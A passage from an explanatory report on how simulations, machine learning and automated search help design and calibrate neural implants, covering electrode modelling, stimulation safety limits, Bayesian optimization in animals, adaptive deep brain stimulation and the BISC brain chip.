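Choosing a coating to limit the foreign-body response is much harder for these methods, because each coating must be judged by the scar that forms. Polybot made 75 recipes two to four times each, for a total of 150 to 300 films. At about 100 films a day, the robot could make and measure them in three days or less. If each coating instead needed four weeks in an animal, running the 45 guided tests one after another would take about three and a half years.

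Researchers could shorten this by implanting several coatings at once. A first round of 30 coatings followed by five rounds of nine would cut the whole search to 24 weeks. The program would have to choose each set of nine before it had results from any of them, so it would learn less from each coating. This schedule also covers only early scarring. In the study of 980 electrodes in people, the shortest implantation lasted 956 days. A search that waited that long for each round would complete about four rounds in ten years.

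A muscle twitches within a fraction of a second of a pulse to its nerve, so an algorithm can adjust the stimulation over many rounds in a single session with a living animal.

Researchers could train a model for coatings on a quicker measurement, such as how many immune cells stick to a sample in a dish. But coatings that do well on this test might still cause scarring, just as AlphaChip layouts with good scores on a quick estimate often had poor timing. A fast measurement can also be ambiguous, as the A-Lab's was. Its robots worked for 17 days, but the correction appeared more than two years after the paper. Before using a dish test to search thousands of coatings, a team could implant 30 varied ones and check whether the test's ranking matches how much scarring each one causes.

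## Simulations that design electrodes and stimulation patterns

The electric field around an electrode follows well-known equations, so researchers can test thousands of electrode shapes or currents on a computer before anyone builds the electrode. They start from the anatomy of the nerve or brain region, calculate the field, its effect on each nerve fibre and which fibres fire, and then score the result. However, no simulator can reliably predict how much scar will form around an implant.

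### From an electrode to a firing fibre

The simplest case is an electrode so small that it counts as a point, in tissue that conducts equally well everywhere. At a distance *r*, a current *I* produces this voltage:

V = ρI / (4πr)

Here ρ is the tissue's resistivity. *Asynchronous axonal firing patterns evoked via continuous subthreshold kilohertz stimulation* uses a conductivity of 0.3 siemens per metre for the tissue around the median nerve in the arm, or a resistivity of about 3.3 ohm-metres. At that resistivity, a negative current of 0.1 milliamps produces about −26.5 millivolts at 1 mm and half that at 2 mm.

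Voltage alone doesn't make a fibre fire. Many fibres have an insulating sheath, called myelin, with gaps (nodes) where current can cross the membrane. If the voltage outside were the same at every node, no current would flow along the fibre. If it rose steadily from node to node, as much current would reach each node from one side as left on the other. A node gets a net push only where the voltage along the fibre curves, and the second difference measures this:

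push = V(left node) − 2 × V(this node) + V(right node)

This is approximately the second derivative of the voltage along the fibre, multiplied by the square of the node spacing. For a fibre 1 mm from the electrode with nodes 1 mm apart, the neighbouring nodes are √2 mm from the electrode, where the voltage is −18.76 millivolts:

push = −18.76 + (2 × 26.53) − 18.76 ≈ 15.5 mV

A positive push moves the node towards firing. Nodes are farther apart on thicker fibres, at roughly 100 times the fibre's diameter, so the voltage changes more from one node to the next. The same calculation for two fibres at three distances gives:

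| Distance | Voltage at nearest node | Push on a 10 µm fibre | Push on a 5 µm fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | −26.5 mV | 15.5 mV | 5.6 mV |
| 1.5 mm | −17.7 mV | 5.9 mV | 1.8 mV |
| 2 mm | −13.3 mV | 2.8 mV | 0.8 mV |

Doubling the distance halves the voltage but cuts the push on the thick fibre by more than 80%. The thick fibre at 1.5 mm still gets a slightly stronger push than the thin one at 1 mm. An electrode placed beside thin fibres may therefore activate thicker ones farther away first, which is a problem if activating the thicker fibres causes side effects.

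The point formula assumes a uniform medium without boundaries, and *A computational model to design wide field-of-view optic nerve neuroprostheses* states this assumption for its own calculation. Real nerves contain bundles of fibres called fascicles, each in a sheath that conducts poorly. To model these nerves, researchers use finite-element modelling, which divides the anatomy into small blocks and computes the voltage throughout. *The human vagal complex* used 8 to 10 million blocks for each of one donor's two vagus nerves, which connect the brainstem to most organs of the chest and abdomen.

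The push gives only a first estimate of whether a fibre fires, because channels in its membrane also take time to open and close. The standard model of a myelinated fibre, called MRG after McIntyre, Richardson and Grill, solves equations for these channels at every node. To find the weakest pulse that makes the fibre fire, the software starts with one strength that does and one that doesn't, then repeatedly halves the range between them by testing the midpoint. The open-source Python package *PyFibers* runs such calculations.

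The last step is to score each pattern, and people have to choose the scoring rule because the software can't calculate from the physics how bad a side effect would be for a patient. Suppose pattern A activates 80% of the target fibres and 30% of the others, while pattern B activates 60% and 5%. If the score is the first percentage minus the second, B scores higher, by 55 to 50. If unwanted activation counts half as much, A scores higher, by 65 to 57.5.

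### Deep-brain electrodes tested in cats

A non-rechargeable battery in a deep brain stimulator lasts three to five years, and replacing it requires surgery. In *Design and in vivo evaluation of more efficient and selective deep brain stimulation electrodes*, Howell, Huynh and Grill (2015) designed electrodes in simulation and tested them in living animals. They modelled three contacts on a shaft, surrounded by half a millimetre of scar and then by brain tissue. A genetic algorithm varied eight numbers: the heights of the three contacts, the two gaps between them and the three voltages. It scored each design partly on the power needed to activate half of the target fibres.

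The best shape depended on which way the fibres ran. For fibres at right angles to the shaft, contacts between 3.5 and 10 mm tall used 45–84% less power than the standard 1.5 mm contact. A taller contact has less electrical resistance and is close to more of these fibres. For fibres running along the shaft, the standard contact was close to the best height. A tall contact flattens the voltage along its length, so the second difference shrinks and the fibres are stimulated less strongly.

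Other designs were better at avoiding unwanted fibres. When the standard contact activated half of the parallel fibres, it also activated 44–48% of the perpendicular ones. Two unequal contacts with opposite voltages reduced that to 0–14%.

The team then built prototypes and measured muscle responses in anaesthetized cats. A 6 mm contact placed across the sciatic nerve in the leg did no better than the standard one, and used less power only after the team moved it 3 mm to one side. In the model, the target fibres were spread along the whole shaft, whereas the cat's nerve was narrow and lay against one part of it. The long cylinder also used less power in the brain when it was off-centre in this way.

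The model predicted that a row of negative contacts would favour perpendicular fibres over parallel ones. It did so in the sciatic nerve, but in the brain it favoured parallel fibres. The prediction failed there because the model's fibres were straight, while the brain fibres bend as they pass the electrode. When Howell and colleagues added the bends, the model gave thresholds consistent with the reversal, and two further experiments agreed. The model's physics was therefore good enough to explain the result once the anatomy was corrected.

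### Fast substitutes for the fibre model

Howell and colleagues simulated 100 fibres at a time, but the human vagus nerve has about 100,000, and a search may need to try thousands of patterns on them. The voltages from several contacts add up, so the software needs to solve the field only once for each contact. But every combination of currents needs its own simulation of firing, because two currents that each fail to activate a fibre may activate it together. Romeni (2024) says in *Biophysically accurate and machine learning-based surrogate models to optimize neuroprosthesis design* that this amount of computation has kept detailed models from being used for true optimization.

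Grill's laboratory at Duke University developed a faster substitute called S-MF. The researchers kept only the parts of the fibre's anatomy that matter most for starting and carrying an impulse, and used machine learning to set the electrical parameters so that the simplified fibre matched the MRG model. According to Duke Pratt School of Engineering's *Optimizing Electrical Stimulation Therapies with Machine Learning* (2024), S-MF can simulate more than 50,000 fibres in the time the standard software takes for one. The gain comes from running the fibres in parallel on graphics processors, so S-MF is not much faster for a single fibre.

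Duke says S-MF's accuracy is comparable to MRG's over a wide range of fibres and pulses. Because this comparison is with another model, any errors in MRG's predictions about living fibres will probably carry over to S-MF. As a demonstration, the team used the software to search for stimulation patterns that would activate the fibres in one half of the vagus nerve and leave the other half silent. It found them for models of both human and pig nerves. Half a nerve is a convenient test target, but a treatment must reach the fibres that serve a particular organ, wherever they lie.

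Simulations can also be sped up without machine learning. *Towards enhanced functionality of vagus neuroprostheses through in silico optimized stimulation* describes a vagus model that leaves out irrelevant lengths of fibre and uses fine detail only where the stimulus acts strongly on the fibre. This saves the most time on fibres without myelin, which are especially slow to simulate. *The generalized activating function* (2025) extends the second-difference formula to include current flowing along the fibre and leaking through its membrane. Its predictions matched full simulations of spinal cord stimulation and cut computing time from hours to seconds. Researchers can also see what a formula like this leaves out, which is another advantage.

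### A better pulse for cochlear implants

In a cochlear implant, stimulating the nerve can use up to 90% of the power, and the battery takes up much of the external unit. In *Optimizing stimulus energy for cochlear implants with a machine learning model*, de Nobel, Kononova and colleagues (2023) searched for a pulse shape that would use less energy. They first trained a neural network to replace a detailed model of the auditory nerve. The network received 85 numbers, five for the voltage along a nerve fibre and 80 for the current at successive moments, and predicted how strong the pulse had to be to make the fibre fire. It was about 100,000 times faster than the original model.

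The researchers tested its accuracy unusually well. They used R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average. When they split 12.4 million simulations at random into training and test sets, nearly every method they tried looked excellent. They then withheld entire pulse shapes from training:

| Method | R², random split | R², unseen pulse shapes |
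|---|---|---|
| Convolutional neural network | 0.987 | 0.963 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.995 | 0.920 |
| Random forest | 0.983 | 0.824 |
| Simpler neural network | 0.998 | 0.665 |

The method that scored best on the random split scored worst on new pulse shapes. A search for better pulses has to try new shapes, so the scores on new shapes (second column) are the more useful guide, and the team chose the convolutional network.

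An evolutionary algorithm then searched for the pulse that needed the least energy. Implant pulses must deliver no net charge, so the program subtracted each pulse's average from all its values. For example, a pulse of (3, 1, −1, 1) averages 1, so it becomes (2, 0, −2, 0). The best pulses had a long negative phase followed by a rounded positive peak, and used 8–45% less energy than the usual square pulse, depending on duration.

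de Nobel and colleagues confirmed these savings in the original nerve model, which rules out the possibility that the search had merely exploited errors in the network. If stimulation takes 90% of an implant's power, the savings would come to 7–41% of the total, provided that the circuits can produce a curved pulse as cheaply as a square one. The study did not include listeners, so it can't show whether speech would sound the same.

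### Designing the whole implant for a nerve in the arm

Romeni, Losanno and Koert (2023), researchers at EPFL in Lausanne, automated more of the design in *Combining biophysical models and machine learning to optimize implant geometry*. They worked on electrodes for the human median nerve, which controls muscles in the forearm and hand. A surgeon threads each electrode crosswise through the nerve, and it has several contacts along its length. Their software chose the electrodes' dimensions, number and insertion points, and the current to send through each contact.

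*A method and system for optimizing design, implantation, and stimulation protocols* (Romeni and Micera, 2024), a related patent, describes software that starts with the nerve's anatomy and adjusts the electrode's shape and position using a geometric score, which avoids simulating every candidate. The software then runs a finite-element model of the chosen design and records how much voltage each contact produces at every node of every fibre.

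This record, called a lead field matrix, lets the software calculate the voltages from a new pattern quickly, without solving the field again. Suppose that 10 microamps through contact 1 changes the voltage at a node by −4 millivolts, and the same current through contact 2 changes it by −1 millivolt. Sending 20 microamps through contact 1 and −10 through contact 2 changes it by −8 + 1 = −7 millivolts. The software simulates the fibres' responses in full for some of the possible patterns.

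In the median-nerve study, a machine-learning surrogate then estimated the responses to other stimulation patterns. The search used particle swarm optimization, which repeatedly adjusts a group of candidate designs, moving each one towards both its own best earlier version and the best design in the group so far. In simulation, the resulting patterns selectively activated each muscle that the median nerve serves.

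On the scale of four degrees, this is close to implementing a human specification, since people chose the nerve, the type of electrode and the goal. The work was also done entirely in simulation, using software that had detailed information about the nerve. Romeni and colleagues attribute the very high selectivity partly to that information, so their result is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast for a typical patient.

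A group at ETH Zürich used a similar approach to design a new electrode for the pudendal and sacral nerves, which are involved in bladder, bowel and sexual function. In *Design of an adaptable intrafascicular electrode (AIR) for selective nerve stimulation*, Ciotti, Cimolato and colleagues (2023) modelled fibres along curving and branching fascicles, and also used quick geometric estimates to choose the design.

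### Why the usual safety rule can't guide a search

A pattern that activates the right fibres may still injure them. The best-known safety limit is the Shannon rule of 1992, which relates the charge in each phase of a pulse (*Q*, in microcoulombs) to that charge divided by the contact's area (*D*, in microcoulombs per square centimetre):

log D = k − log Q

Stimulation above the line is supposed to be damaging. Researchers commonly set *k* at 1.85. Since D = Q / A for a contact of area *A*, the largest charge allowed is:

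Q = √(A × 10^k)

For a contact of 0.06 square centimetres, about the size used in deep brain stimulation, this gives √(0.06 × 70.8), or roughly 2 microcoulombs. The density is then 34 microcoulombs per square centimetre, close to the limit of 30 that the US regulator has approved for such stimulators. Smaller contacts give very different results:

| Contact area | Charge allowed per phase | Charge density |
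|---|---|---|
| 0.06 cm² | 2.06 µC | 34 µC/cm² |
| 2,000 µm² | 0.038 µC | 1,880 µC/cm² |
| 200 µm² | 0.012 µC | 5,950 µC/cm² |

Under the rule, every hundredfold cut in contact area raises the permitted charge density tenfold, without limit. For a contact of 2,000 square micrometres, it permits 1,880 microcoulombs per square centimetre, but a platinum contact would probably start splitting water long before that. The rule came from experiments on cat brains with contacts of 0.01 to 0.5 square centimetres, so no data support it at these smaller sizes. Li, Frederick and colleagues (2024), in *NeurostimML*, cite work in which contacts smaller than 2,000 square micrometres damaged tissue at levels the rule allows. That work led to a separate limit of 4 nanocoulombs per phase, about a ninth of what the rule permits for a 2,000-square-micrometre contact.

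This matters more for an optimizer than for an engineer, who would notice an absurd charge density. Small contacts can often target fibres more precisely, so a program whose only safety limit was the Shannon rule could keep shrinking them and raising the density. The rule can also be too strict. Li and colleagues mention long-term cochlear stimulation at over 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, above the Shannon limit, that did not reduce auditory neuron function.

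To test the rule, they collected 385 combinations of stimulation settings from 58 studies and noted whether each had damaged tissue. The rule classified 63.9% correctly at best, compared with about half for guessing. With *k* at 1.85, it classified roughly two-thirds of the damaging settings as safe. Adding the two limits, 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre for large contacts and 4 nanocoulombs for tiny ones, raised accuracy only to 64.7%.

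A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, did much better using 13 features, including pulse shape and the charge delivered per day. It classified 88.3% of 77 held-out combinations correctly and missed one of the 33 damaging ones. But Li and colleagues split the data at random, so combinations from one study could appear in both training and testing. They also chose the final version partly by its score on those 77. In the cochlear study, a random forest became much less accurate on unfamiliar pulses, and a new electrode could cause a similar drop here.

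An optimizer tends to exploit the errors of even an accurate classifier, as with the surrogates for radio circuits. A cautious team would use the classifier to reject designs, set separate limits on charge and charge density, and test the final settings in animals.

### What the models don't know about a patient

Some conclusions hold for almost everyone. An electrode's effect on a fibre falls steeply with distance, thick fibres respond before thin ones at the same distance, and a tall contact is poor at activating fibres that run alongside it. The saving from a better pulse shape probably also carries over fairly well from person to person, because it depends largely on how the membrane responds over time, although fibres differ in this too. Felsheim, Sly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards model-based characterization of individual electrically stimulated nerve fibers*, fitted models to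 single auditory fibres because averages over many fibres can hide details of how each responds.

Which contact should activate which muscle depends on where the fibres are. In the earlier example, if the 10-micrometre fibre lies 1.5 mm from the electrode instead of the assumed 1 mm, the push falls from 15.5 to 5.9 millivolts. The stimulator would then need about 2.6 times the current, enough to activate many other fibres. Howell and colleagues note that a deep brain stimulation electrode 2–3 mm out of place can lose some or all of its benefit.

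The vagus nerve is especially hard to model for an individual patient. *Deep-learning segmentation of fascicles from microCT of the human vagus nerve* reports that its fascicles split or merge about every 0.56 mm, and that their number, size and position vary between samples. Most models take one cross-section and extend it unchanged along the nerve. *The human vagal complex* extended one over 50 mm, a distance over which the fascicles would split or merge about 90 times at that rate. A pattern that activates exactly half of the modelled nerve may therefore not activate half of the patient's. *Laterality, sexual dimorphism, and human vagal projectome heterogeneity shape neuromodulation* reports that the nerve also mixes motor, sensory and autonomic fibres of many sizes, so the same current affects neighbouring fibres differently.

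Scar tissue adds another unknown distance between a stimulator and the nerve fibres. *Multi-scale computational modeling of magnetoelectric nanoparticle-dispersed conductive nanofibers for peripheral nerve modulation* simulates a tiny stimulator between 0.5 and 10 micrometres from a nerve fibre. The layer of immune cells around a brain electrode is thicker than 10 micrometres, so if a similar layer formed around a stimulator in a nerve, the fibres would be outside the tested range.

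One response is to design for a nerve whose anatomy is mostly unknown. *Model-based geometrical optimisation and in vivo validation* (2019) describes a cuff electrode for the vagus nerve, optimized on a model of the nerve as a uniform cylinder with no fascicles. The researchers scored designs using two simulated fibres, one a third of the way to the centre and one two-thirds, then tested the cuff in living animals. This approach gives up the selectivity that detailed anatomy could provide, but the design doesn't depend on fascicles that a patient may not have.

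Another approach is to infer the anatomy from the patient's responses. Researchers normally learn which fibres serve which muscle only by dissecting nerves from cadavers. Romeni, Ziliotto and colleagues (2023) propose using recruitment curves, which show how strongly each muscle responds as the current through a contact rises. If a muscle responds at a low current, its fibres are probably near that contact. In simulation, the estimated positions were accurate enough to find optimal stimulation patterns for the original fibres. *Towards Electrophysiological and Histological Mapping of Upper Limb Nerves in Pigs* (2025) describes a related experiment in which researchers stimulated pigs' forelimb nerves with patterns expected to be selective, recorded the muscles, and compared the responses with the anatomy they later saw under the microscope.

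Recruitment curves recorded through an implant come too late to guide its shape or placement, but they can still guide the choice of currents. This favours implants with more contacts than any one pattern needs. Howell and colleagues simulated a 12-contact array that nearly matched each of their ten specialized designs when they changed only its voltages. With such an array, a surgeon wouldn't need to know beforehand which way every fibre runs, and software could search for the best pattern once the patient's muscles or symptoms began to respond.

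## Experiments on animals, people and cultured neurons

Researchers have let algorithms search for good stimulation settings in living rats and monkeys, without a model of the animal's anatomy.

An algorithm could design three parts of a neural interface: the device (its electrodes, circuits, coil and package), the settings (which contacts carry current, how much and when), and the software that turns nerve signals into something useful, such as the movement of a leg. Most evidence from living tissue concerns the settings and the software. In the main experiments, engineers designed the implants and algorithms helped to run them.

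The deep-brain electrodes that Howell and colleagues tested in cats come closest to an exception. But a genetic algorithm only adjusted the contacts on a shaft that people had designed, and it did not design the circuits or packaging.

### Finding the right electrode in a rat's brain

In 2023, Marco Bonizzato, Numa Dancause and colleagues at the Université de Montréal reported an algorithm that tuned implants without human help. According to Neuroscience News' *Advance in Intelligent Neuroprosthetics May Benefit Those With Motor Diseases*, it worked in the brain and the spinal cord, in rats and monkeys, and in healthy and injured animals. It also beat other search methods after testing a fraction of the possible settings.

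*Gaussian-process-based Bayesian optimization for neurostimulation interventions in rats* (Choinière, Guay-Hottin and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure in detail. A surgeon places an array of 32 electrodes in the part of the brain that controls a rat's hind leg, and puts recording wires in the leg muscles. The algorithm picks an electrode, the stimulator sends current through it, and the wires measure the muscle's response. The aim is to find the electrode that produces the strongest response in a chosen muscle.

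The algorithm is a form of Bayesian optimization, but it doesn't choose tests by expected improvement. It gives each electrode this score and tries the highest:

score = predicted response + κ × uncertainty

Suppose the model predicts a response of 60 for electrode A, with an uncertainty of 5, and 45 for electrode B, with an uncertainty of 20. If κ is 0.5, A scores higher, at 62.5 to 55. If κ is 2, B scores higher, at 85 to 70. Raising κ makes the algorithm explore more, so a low κ suits an implant that is already treating someone, because the algorithm then spends more of the session on settings known to work.

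With only 32 electrodes, the researchers could also test every one to find out which was best. When searching for a location, the algorithm needed to try 25–50% of the options, or 8 to 16 electrodes on this array. Choinière and colleagues consider this small saving their worst case, because neighbouring electrodes could produce quite different responses.

The saving was much larger in a search over five settings, where testing 1% of the combinations was enough. Some of these settings, such as the width and frequency of the pulses, had smoother effects. If each of five settings had ten possible values, there would be 100,000 combinations. At one test per second, trying them all would take about 28 hours, and trying 1% would take 17 minutes. Choosing each test adds little delay. With 10,000 combinations to choose from, an ordinary computer took 130 milliseconds to pick the 500th test, and a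 graphics processor took 7.

The algorithm can also start from a map of responses in other animals, or in the same animal on an earlier day. When the best setting changes, as it may after a stroke or as a disease gets worse, researchers can therefore repeat the search without starting from nothing.

Combinations of electrodes are harder to optimize than single electrodes. *Bayesian optimization for automated neurostimulation* (Laferrière, Bonizzato and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment on a capuchin monkey that aimed to activate two muscles 40 milliseconds apart, using two pulses. Ten electrodes give 100 ordered pairs, even before timing is considered. The algorithm first learned what each electrode did alone. The team used those results to predict the effect of each pair, so the algorithm only had to learn how far each pair departed from the prediction. This worked much better than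 searching the pairs directly.

### Symptoms that are slow or noisy

A muscle response is about the easiest target for such an algorithm because it is quick and easy to measure. Mood, pain and concentration are much harder targets.

Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025), in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, simulated patients whose responses were as noisy as those in published neurological and psychiatric studies. Standard Bayesian optimization became unreliable at effect sizes below 0.3, measured as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual measurements. To detect a difference of 0.3 between two settings 80% of the time, a researcher needs about 175 measurements of each, which takes nearly a year if the patient rates a symptom once a day.

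The algorithm failed mainly because it tested the edges of the permitted range too often. The program in the plastic-film example also chose settings at the edge. A wasted film is a small loss, but the edge of a stimulation range may be the strongest current the doctor allows.

The method can cope with a noisier target when it has only one setting to adjust. *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement* describes six rats doing a task that required switching between rules. The algorithm adjusted the stimulation strength after each trial to shorten the rat's reaction time. In all six rats, it settled on a strength above zero, similar to the one researchers found by testing settings across the whole range.

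In experiments on people, researchers also have to decide what to optimize. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* describes a method similar to choosing glasses, in which patients try a series of settings and compare each with the last. The method accounts for what patients care about, but their needs change over time and the results are hard to reproduce.

### Calibrating an artificial retina

Using an artificial retina requires knowing what each electrode does to each nearby nerve cell. Shah, Madugula and colleagues studied this problem in *Efficient characterization of electrically evoked responses for neural interfaces*, using pieces of monkey retina kept alive outside the body on an array of 512 electrodes. Testing the electrodes one by one took about an hour. The time grows in proportion to the number of electrodes, so testing an array with ten times as many would take about ten hours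 in a clinic.

One shortcut is to listen before stimulating. If an electrode records large spikes from a cell, the part of the cell that starts the spikes is probably close, and a small current should activate it. The team modelled the relation as:

threshold ≈ x + y / spike size

Suppose *x* is 10 and *y* is 600, in arbitrary units. A spike of size 50 then predicts a threshold of 22, and a spike of size 150 predicts 14. The team estimated the likely values of *x* and *y* from 199 pairs of cells and electrodes in earlier recordings, with separate curves for the cell body and its long fibre. They can therefore make a reasonable guess at the threshold for every pair in a new retina before the first pulse.

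Another shortcut is to adapt the tests as results come in. The algorithm sends a few pulses through every electrode, estimates how uncertain each response still is, and gives more of the next batch to the electrodes with the most uncertain responses. Both shortcuts gave more accurate estimates than the ordinary method for the same number of pulses. They performed about equally well, so the less demanding one, using old recordings, may be enough for a clinic.

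However, the team compared the two shortcuts on simulated responses based on a real retina, because the recordings didn't contain enough repetitions. The team also used real recordings to test a faster method of separating spikes from the electrical interference caused by the stimulation. The faster method agreed with a human analyst on 161 of 241 pairs, compared with 173 for an older method, but its results changed less when the number of repetitions was reduced from 24 to 5.

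### Stimulators that adjust themselves

A conventional deep brain stimulator delivers the same current all day, while an adaptive one records brain activity and adjusts the current in response. In Parkinson's disease, adaptive stimulators usually track beta activity, a rhythm that tends to be stronger when movement is worse. In the version with two thresholds, the stimulator raises the current when beta activity goes above the upper threshold and lowers it when beta activity falls below the lower one.

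The rule is simple, and people set its limits. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* lists choosing the signal and defining the thresholds among the difficulties for doctors who program the stimulator. Electrical interference can also make the stimulator adjust in the wrong direction. Trials of adaptive stimulation are therefore good evidence about whether an implant can safely control its own output, but they provide little evidence about AI's ability to design one.

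The results so far are mixed:

| Study | People | Could patients know which mode was on? | Adaptive compared with continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled analysis of 19 small studies | Fewer than 15 in each | Not given | Movement symptoms about 34% better, about 55% less stimulation energy |
| ADAPT-PD, at home | 68 enrolled | Yes | Significant improvement |
| Two weeks in each mode, at home | 8 | Yes | Well-being better, movement not clearly better |
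| Walking tests in a laboratory | 7 | No | About equal |

The review *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* gives the pooled figures and describes ADAPT-PD as the first large home trial with a commercial device. The trial included a randomized comparison of two adaptive modes in 30 participants and followed 40 for about ten months. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* notes that the comparisons with continuous stimulation were unblinded, so some of the benefit could come from patients' expectations.

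The eight-person study has the same problem. Six of the eight chose to stay on adaptive stimulation, but only three improved significantly in individual analyses.

*Beta burst-driven adaptive deep brain stimulation for gait impairment* has the best design of the four but is also the smallest, with seven patients. Neither the patients nor the assessors knew which mode was on. One mode changed the current at random, a control that can show whether the timing of the changes matters. Adaptive stimulation reduced freezing, in which a person suddenly can't step forward, about as well as continuous stimulation did. With so few patients, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

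Even equal results would be useful if the battery lasted longer. If stimulation used all of a four-year battery's energy, a 55% saving would make it last nearly nine years. The real gain would be smaller because recording and computing also use power. Cui, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *At home monitoring of chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease* that long-term evidence from patients' homes is still limited.

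### What people decided in a high-density implant

BISC, a brain implant from Columbia University and its partners, shows how many decisions go into the device itself. It is a single chip, 12 millimetres square and less than 50 micrometres thick, that lies on the surface of the brain. *A wireless subdural-contained brain–computer interface with 65,536 electrodes and 1,024 channels* (2025) explains the main choices:

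| Question | The team's choice | Reason or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Where should the electrodes go? | On the brain's surface, under its outer membrane | Little damage, but no large-scale recording of single-neuron spikes so far |
| Where should the electronics go? | On the same chip as the electrodes | No bundle of wires, but very little room for each circuit |
| How many electrodes should record at once? | 1,024 of the 65,536 | The radio link can't carry more |
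| What should the electrodes be made of? | Titanium nitride | It blocks steady voltages that would swamp the amplifier |
| What should stay outside the body? | The power source and the link to a computer | Less heat in the brain, but the patient would have to wear a bulky 151-gram unit |

The limit of 1,024 follows from simple arithmetic. Each channel takes 8,475 samples a second, and each sample needs 12.5 bits, including error correction:

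1,024 × 8,475 × 12.5 ≈ 108 million bits per second

That is the full capacity of the link. Recording from all the electrodes at that rate would take 64 times as much, nearly 7 billion bits per second. The chip already uses up to 64 milliwatts, and the team's heat guideline allows 72 milliwatts for a chip of this area, so there is little power to spare for a faster radio. Dalrymple and colleagues give a looser limit of 80 milliwatts per square centimetre, which would allow about 115 milliwatts.

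The electrode material solved a problem in the circuits. Metal in salt water produces a steady voltage, which designers often block with a capacitor. Here, four electrodes share an amplifier that measures 53 by 58 micrometres, too small to leave room for a capacitor. The surface of titanium nitride behaves like a capacitor in body fluid, so the team used the electrode itself to block the voltage. An AI system that only wrote Verilog, or only searched for better coatings, could not have found this solution, because it depends on both chemistry and circuit design.

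The team's design process was conventional. Engineers wrote the digital controller in SystemVerilog, a newer form of Verilog, and used Cadence's tools to synthesize it and lay it out. They drew the analog circuits with schematic and layout software, and used electromagnetic simulators for the coil and antenna. Much of this resembles work that AI has done elsewhere. A language model could plausibly write the controller, and inverse design might improve the coil. Both would be useful, but neither would make the choices in the table.

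The team made the amplifiers fast enough to capture spikes from single neurons, but the animal experiments didn't show large-scale spiking at the surface, a result no circuit simulator would have predicted. A later version could limit recording to slower signals and use the spare capacity for more channels.

The BISC team recorded from a pig two weeks after implantation and examined its brain at five weeks. Most of the tissue under the chip looked normal, with a mild immune reaction and a small injury near the edge, probably from the tool used to insert the chip. A monkey's implant recorded for up to 64 days. In another procedure, surgeons took less than ten minutes to replace a chip that had been implanted for several months, which is an advantage because engineers expect to improve the device. The chip can also stimulate the brain, but the team has not yet tested this in animals. Calibration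 could be slow, since testing the chip's 16,384 stimulation circuits one at a time would take 32 hours at the retina team's rate of 512 electrodes an hour.

### Reading movement and sight from the brain

Machine learning contributes much more to reading BISC's signals than to designing the chip. In one experiment, a monkey reached for a wand while the chip recorded from the part of the brain that controls movement. The decoder, a linear model, used four frequency bands at 19 time points on 180 working channels, or 13,680 numbers for each prediction. Its estimates of the wrist's speed had a correlation of 0.53 with the real speed, where 1 would be perfect. The model therefore accounted for about 28% of the variation in speed (0.53 squared), which is promising but far from enough for smooth control of a robotic arm.

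A neural network did better with vision. The monkey watched striped patterns that changed every 50 milliseconds, and the network worked out the angle of the stripes from the brain's response. Each prediction carried about 2.27 bits of information:

2.27 bits / 0.05 seconds ≈ 45 bits per second

Picking the correct angle out of 36 every time would give 5.17 bits. Another network located a dot on the screen more accurately with the electrodes at full density than at a quarter of the resolution, which is some justification for packing them so closely.

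Neural signals drift, so a network trained on earlier recordings may become inaccurate within days if an electrode moves or a neuron dies. Developers can refit the software, but they can also record signals that change less. BISC does this with surface electrodes that each pick up the combined activity of many cells. Between day 36 and day 62, the part of the visual field that each channel responded to moved by less than 0.05 degrees from the centre of gaze, on average.

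An implant in a person has lasted longer. *Stimulation parameters of epidural spinal cord stimulation for functional recovery* describes a system that reads the intention to move from the brain and stimulates the spinal cord below an injury. It restored the ability to stand, walk and climb stairs, and its calibration stayed stable for more than a year of home use. Some of the recovery remained when the device was switched off. This is much better evidence of practical value than a correlation from a monkey, but it comes from very few people, and a stable recording site may have contributed as much to the results as the decoder.

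The same review describes another system that stimulates above the injury to restore sensation and below it to restore movement. Deep learning helped choose the stimulation settings for each person, and participants also had some control over them.

### What OpenAI and Merge Labs have announced

Merge Labs, a startup working on brain–computer interfaces, intends to use AI to help develop its device. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says AI will speed up the company's work in "bioengineering, neuroscience and device engineering". OpenAI plans to work with the company on scientific models and other tools, and expects AI to interpret people's intentions from limited, noisy signals.

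The announcement describes plans and gives no results. OpenAI is an investor, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded Merge Labs in a personal capacity, so neither company is a neutral judge of the idea. The plan for interpreting signals is better supported, since decoders already work in people. For device engineering, the best evidence comes from chips outside the body.

Merge Labs may not need much of the electrode research. Built In's *Sam Altman's Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI* reports that the company raised $250 million and claims it will connect with neurons using molecules instead of electrodes, without invasive surgery. SiliconANGLE (2026) traces the company to Forest Neurotech, a nonprofit that built a device for imaging the brain with ultrasound. If molecules replace electrodes, AI might help most by proposing candidates, as it already does for drugs. But someone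 would still have to deliver those molecules to the right cells and show that they remained harmless there for years.

### Neurons in a dish as a faster test

Designers might get quicker answers from cultured neurons. Cortical Labs, an Australian company, grows neurons on an array of electrodes that can stimulate them and record their activity. In its best-known experiment, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) connected a culture to a simplified version of the video game Pong. The electrodes signalled the position of the ball, and the neurons' activity moved the paddle. The neurons received predictable stimulation after a hit and unpredictable stimulation after a miss. The team reported that play improved within five minutes.

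The team also described the cultures as showing "sentience", which drew strong objections. In a published reply, Balcı and colleagues (2023) argued that the evidence did not support claims of intelligence or sentience. The objection seems right, because a network can change its activity in response to feedback without feeling anything, and hitting a ball slightly more often is a weak test of intelligence.

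It hardly matters for testing hardware whether the neurons are sentient. An algorithm could try thousands of pulses in an afternoon on each of many dishes, and reject the pulses that activate the wrong cells or kill them. Cortical Labs now sells a self-contained system that it says can keep neurons alive for up to six months, so tests could also detect some slower effects.

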